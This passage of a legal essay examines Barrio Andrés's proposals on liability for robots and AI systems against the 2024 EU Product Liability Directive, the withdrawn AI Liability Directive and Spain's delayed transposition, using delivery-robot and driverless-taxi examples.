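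Barrio Andrés gives his critics some grounds for concern. In *Cuestiones actuales*, he lists shareholders' limited liability among the benefits of treating companies as persons, then says that robotic personhood could bring similar benefits. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If a manufacturer or owner had the same protection, the pedestrian would have nobody to pursue for the missing €150,000. The manufacturer would also have less reason to pay for testing. This would conflict with his own argument that liability for driverless cars should fall on the party best placed to prevent accidents.

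Whether this happens depends on whether the robot's liability replaces the manufacturer's or is added to it, which he does not settle in either article. The more charitable reading is that it is added, because he also wants to extend product liability, which would make little sense if he meant to release manufacturers. On that reading the objection is much weaker, but the proposal also achieves much less, because the victim can still sue the manufacturer and the robot is just one more defendant with modest assets.

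The Committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible. This is a doubtful account of company law, since limited liability exists so that shareholders need not pay the company's debts. A delivery firm can already place its robots in a subsidiary with little money. Spanish courts can disregard a company that someone uses for improper ends, and they might do the same with an underfunded robot. But the victim would then have to prove the abuse, although the purpose of these reforms is to reduce her burden of proof.

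If Parliament did want to create electronic persons, it could avoid most of the danger by stating that manufacturers and operators remain liable alongside them, and by requiring enough insurance to cover serious injuries.

### Plausible, but remote

In 2024 Barrio Andrés described personhood in two ways that seem to conflict. In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica*, he called it a plausible approach to liability, though more of a medium-term one. In *Cuestiones actuales*, published later that year, he called it a remote possibility for now.

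The two statements are consistent if one is about whether the idea is good and the other is about whether it will happen soon. However, he calls it remote because he thinks machines are unlikely to develop self-awareness and sensitivity within the next decade. That reason matters if a robot has to deserve personhood, but not if personhood is a way to pay victims, since companies are legal persons without being self-aware.

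He comes close to drawing this distinction himself. After the remark about self-awareness, he says that the lack of personhood may make it harder to compensate victims, then turns to the company model, which does not depend on consciousness. But he finds it more plausible that robots will gain rights because people grow attached to humanoid ones, which might lead lawmakers to forbid abusing them. Such a law would not help anyone a robot injures.

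## How far does EU and Spanish law now meet his proposals?

In *Cuestiones actuales*, Barrio Andrés described two draft EU directives as complements to the AI Act, which has no liability rules. One would make fault and causation easier to prove when an AI system causes harm. The other would replace the 1985 Directive with product liability rules suited to AI and to the reuse and repair of goods. He reported that work on both had stopped after the European Parliament elections of June 2024. According to a footnote added as the article went to press, the EU had just published the product liability directive.

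He was too pessimistic about the product liability draft. Parliament had approved its position in March 2024, before the elections, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed in October. The other draft did stall, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The article gives only the new directive's title, in a footnote, and doesn't assess the final text. The new directive largely meets his first proposal, a wider product liability regime, but does little for the other four. Spain has apparently not yet put it into effect.

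### A product that keeps changing

The 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), still requires the victim to prove the same things as the 1985 directive did. The main changes concern software, which is now expressly a product whether it runs on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. In Europe, this largely removes the doubt Barrio Andrés found in American law about whether software is a product or a service.

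The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) give the example of the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The map update that sends a delivery robot into a pedestrian is very similar. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a robot maker builds such software into its robot, the robot maker, not the developers, is liable for the software's defects.

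The 1985 Directive let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. That defence would greatly help the manufacturer of a machine that changes every week. The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but denies it where the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety, if this was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, even through another company. The manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install an update that it supplied.

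A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning. Recital 32 is more forceful, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Barrio Andrés asks whether to blame the designer for what a system learned after it left the factory, and under this recital the answer is yes.

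The articles don't go as far as the recital. Article 7 keeps the old test of expected safety, adds the safety that the law requires, and lists learning as one circumstance among several. Suppose the delivery robot learns to save time by taking corners tightly, and knocks down a pedestrian coming the other way. The manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing out that nobody programmed this, but it can argue that the robot was still as safe as anyone could expect. Recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, so a court that starts from article 7 might sometimes accept that argument, although a court that applies recital 32 literally will almost never do so. Under the Directive, the pedestrian also can't prove a defect merely by showing that next month's version would have braked in time.

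### Who pays, and for what

Barrio Andrés worried about how many people might have contributed to an accident. The 2024 Directive deals with this by letting the victim claim from both the manufacturer of the robot and the manufacturer of a defective component, including software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if there is neither, from the company that handles storage and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable if she asks it who supplied the product and it doesn't answer within a month. Where several companies are liable, national law must let her recover the whole sum from any one of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves.

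For driverless cars, this removes most of the ambiguity in the word "manufacturer". If the driving software is defective, its developer and the company that built it into the car are both liable.

The Directive's list of liable parties does not include the owner or the user. A delivery company that merely runs the robot is therefore not liable under the Directive. It would be liable if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it without the manufacturer's involvement and put it back into service. The EU has thus followed Barrio Andrés's preference for making the manufacturer pay, and has left the liability of operators to national law.

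The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, and only people, not companies, can claim for their losses. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive.

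These limits matter because Barrio Andrés defines robots broadly. If a share-trading algorithm loses someone's savings, or a robotic pet exploits its owner's affection to sell unnecessary upgrades, the loss is purely economic. Product liability law is still most useful for machines that can physically injure people.

### Proving the defect

Barrio Andrés's main practical complaint was that the manufacturer has all the information and the victim has to pay for experts. The 2024 Directive addresses this by requiring the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in a form that is easy to understand. This may mean compiling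 new documents, which is useful when the original evidence consists of several million lines of machine records.

The Directive also contains rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows either that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a type normally consistent with such a defect.

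A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link with the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity and state that the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

If the driverless taxi in Madrid drove through a red light in clear weather, the victim can rely on an obvious malfunction. If it braked half a second late for someone stepping out from behind a van, she can obtain the records and ask the court to accept that a defect is likely. She may still need an expert to persuade the court, but the expert no longer has to do the expensive work of reconstructing exactly what went wrong inside the software.

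The Directive's disclosure rules apply only to a defendant in the proceedings and don't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the delivery company holds the robot's log and the pedestrian is suing only the manufacturer, she has to rely on Spanish procedural law to get it.

### The defect nobody could have found

A manufacturer can still avoid liability through the development-risk defence. It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it put the product on the market or while the product was under its control. Courts must apply the standard of the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot use the defence merely because it did not know about the defect.

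This defence could apply in the case that troubled Barrio Andrés most, in which everyone was careful and the machine still did something strange. It should succeed there only if nobody knew how to look for that kind of failure. A defect can be discoverable even when the particular act it causes is unpredictable. If researchers already know that systems trained in a certain way sometimes misread pedestrians carrying umbrellas, the defect was discoverable, even though nobody could have said when or where the robot would make the mistake. It is hard to predict how generously courts will read the defence, because recital 32 supports holding the manufacturer liable.

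The Directive allows countries to keep existing exceptions to the defence. They may also introduce new exceptions for specific categories of product, if these exceptions serve a public interest and are proportionate. A government that shared Barrio Andrés's worry about machines that learn could use this power to remove the defence for delivery robots, for example.

### The rest of his list

Barrio Andrés wanted black boxes in robots and AI systems generally. EU law gives this some indirect support, but its scope is narrower. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to fit recorders, but if another law requires a product to record how it operates and the product can't, the court presumes that it is defective. The AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems could trigger this presumption once it applies. The Directive also gives victims a way to see the records, which his proposal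 left out.

There is no register of individual robots. The AI Act provides for an EU database of certain high-risk systems, but an entry for a type of system would not help an injured pedestrian find out who owns the particular robot involved.

The 2024 Directive does not make insurance compulsory. It only requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, as part of a review due by December 2030. It allows countries to use a fund, preferably one without public money, to compensate victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. That is close to the fund idea Barrio Andrés took from Froomkin, but each country can decide whether to have one. As for personhood, the Directive places liability only on existing natural and legal persons.

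EU law now meets one of his less prominent proposals, a uniform solution to liability for robot accidents. He thought the subject was ripe for one in both the United States and the EU because uniform rules would reduce the cost of litigation. The Directive forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules on the matters it covers, except where it provides otherwise. These uniform rules cover only liability that depends on a defect.

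### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal, of September 2022, would have changed only how claimants could prove claims based on fault, leaving each country's definition of fault alone. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

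The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant first had to establish fault by showing the breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm. She also had to show that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused her injury, and it had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output or failure. The court would then presume this influence. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

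This would have matched Barrio Andrés's suggestion that unclear cases might call for presumptions of fault and causation. It would not have introduced the strict liability he predicted, so a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have owed nothing.

Parliament had asked for much more in its resolution of 20 October 2020, in which it also declared personhood for AI unnecessary. Its draft regulation would have made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable. The operator could have avoided liability by proving force majeure, but not by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. It would have needed insurance, and compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury. For other AI systems, liability would still have depended on fault, but the operator would have had to prove that it was not at fault. Of all the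 EU institutions' texts, this draft comes closest to what Barrio Andrés wants for victims.

The Commission left strict liability for a later review, then abandoned the whole proposal. In February 2025 it announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the draft because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so in October. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that companies already had to adapt to the AI Act and the 2024 Directive, and that a third set of rules was premature. Axel Voss, the German member responsible for the draft in Parliament, objected that the decision would leave companies and victims with a patchwork of national rules and would mainly benefit large technology firms.

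The case for withdrawing the proposal is fairly strong for people physically injured by a defective machine, since the 2024 Directive helps them more than the proposal would have, but it is weak for everyone else. Someone who loses money or suffers discrimination because a company used an AI system carelessly can't rely on product liability, and the proposal would have made such claims easier.

### Careless use of a sound robot

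The gap can include even physical injuries. Suppose a delivery robot warns that its camera is dirty and that it should return to base, but the delivery company overrides the warning because it is busy. The robot then fails to detect a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. A court finds no defect because the robot did what a safe robot should do, so the manufacturer owes nothing.

The pedestrian can sue only under article 1902. The override is good evidence of fault, if she can find out about it. She must also prove that the dirty camera caused the collision, and the company will suggest that even with a clean camera the robot would have failed to detect her in the dusk and the rain. Under the withdrawn directive, the court could have presumed this link, and could also have ordered the company to hand over the log if the robot was high-risk. Under Parliament's 2020 plan, she wouldn't have had to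 prove fault. The company would have been strictly liable if the robot was high-risk. Otherwise, it would have had to prove its diligence, which would be difficult after the override.

Spanish law does give the pedestrian some help. The Civil Procedure Act requires courts to consider which party can more easily produce the evidence, so a judge may hold the missing log against the company. A court might also extend the rule on animals, as Quesada Páez suggests. Both routes depend on the judge, and she will not know before she sues whether either will work. This is roughly the uncertainty that Barrio Andrés said the two directives were supposed to prevent.

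### Spain and the December deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the 2024 Directive into national law. Spain appears certain to miss the deadline unless the government acts by emergency decree. The BOE's *Real Decreto 806/2026* (2026) dissolved both chambers of Parliament in October and called elections for 29 November. The new chambers do not meet until 23 December. On 30 November, Europa Press' *Fundación CEFI apuesta por implantar la exoneración de responsabilidad* (2026) described transposition as still to come.

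Spain is often late in transposing EU directives. In October, El Español's *Von der Leyen acusa por escrito al Gobierno de "debilitar" el mercado* (2026) called it the EU's worst offender. The article reported that the Commission's president had complained in writing about untransposed directives and announced faster enforcement.

A lack of preparatory work isn't the obvious explanation. In the month the EU published the Directive, Carrasco Perera (2024), a professor of civil law, identified articles 128 to 146 of Spain's consumer protection statute as the provisions it must amend. By July 2025, Máximo Juan Pérez García had published *Liability for defective products* (2025), which analyses the Directive and proposes how to implement it in Spanish law.

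The delay affects victims because a person can't normally enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. Spanish courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. They should be able to treat software as a product this way. The defence that the defect arose after sale is harder to reinterpret, because the Spanish statute grants it in plain words and a court can't simply delete it. A pedestrian who lost her case for this reason might be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state, but that would mean a second lawsuit.

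Many machines will stay under the old rules even after Spain changes its law. The 2024 Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the driverless taxis already being tested in Madrid probably fall outside it. An older product can still come under the Directive if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, because the product is then treated as newly supplied or put into service on the date of the modification. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and alters or increases the danger. Entirely new driving software installed in 2027 might bring a taxi under the Directive, but a routine correction would not.

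Spain will have few choices to make about the core rules, and lobbying has concentrated on those few. Since 1994 Spanish law has denied manufacturers of medicines the development-risk defence. Europa Press reports that the CEFI foundation calls for the new law to allow them that defence, in a study by 14 lawyers who specialise in liability for medicines. The lawyers also warn that a generous transposition of the presumptions could in practice reverse the burden of proof, and they ask for safeguards. The director of the think tank ECIPE said that insurance premiums could rise by about 40%.

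The cost deserves attention, but Spain has little freedom to make the presumptions harder to use, because an additional hurdle would probably breach the ban on rules more lenient to defendants. To benefit from the presumption for complex cases, a claimant must already show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

Spain has much more freedom over operators, because the Directive doesn't affect national rules that base liability on something other than a defect. Its recitals give the example of strict liability for operators whose genetically engineered organisms cause harm. The Directive therefore doesn't stop the Spanish Parliament from making the operators of delivery robots strictly liable and requiring them to insure. Those rules would also protect the pedestrian hit by the robot with the dirty camera.
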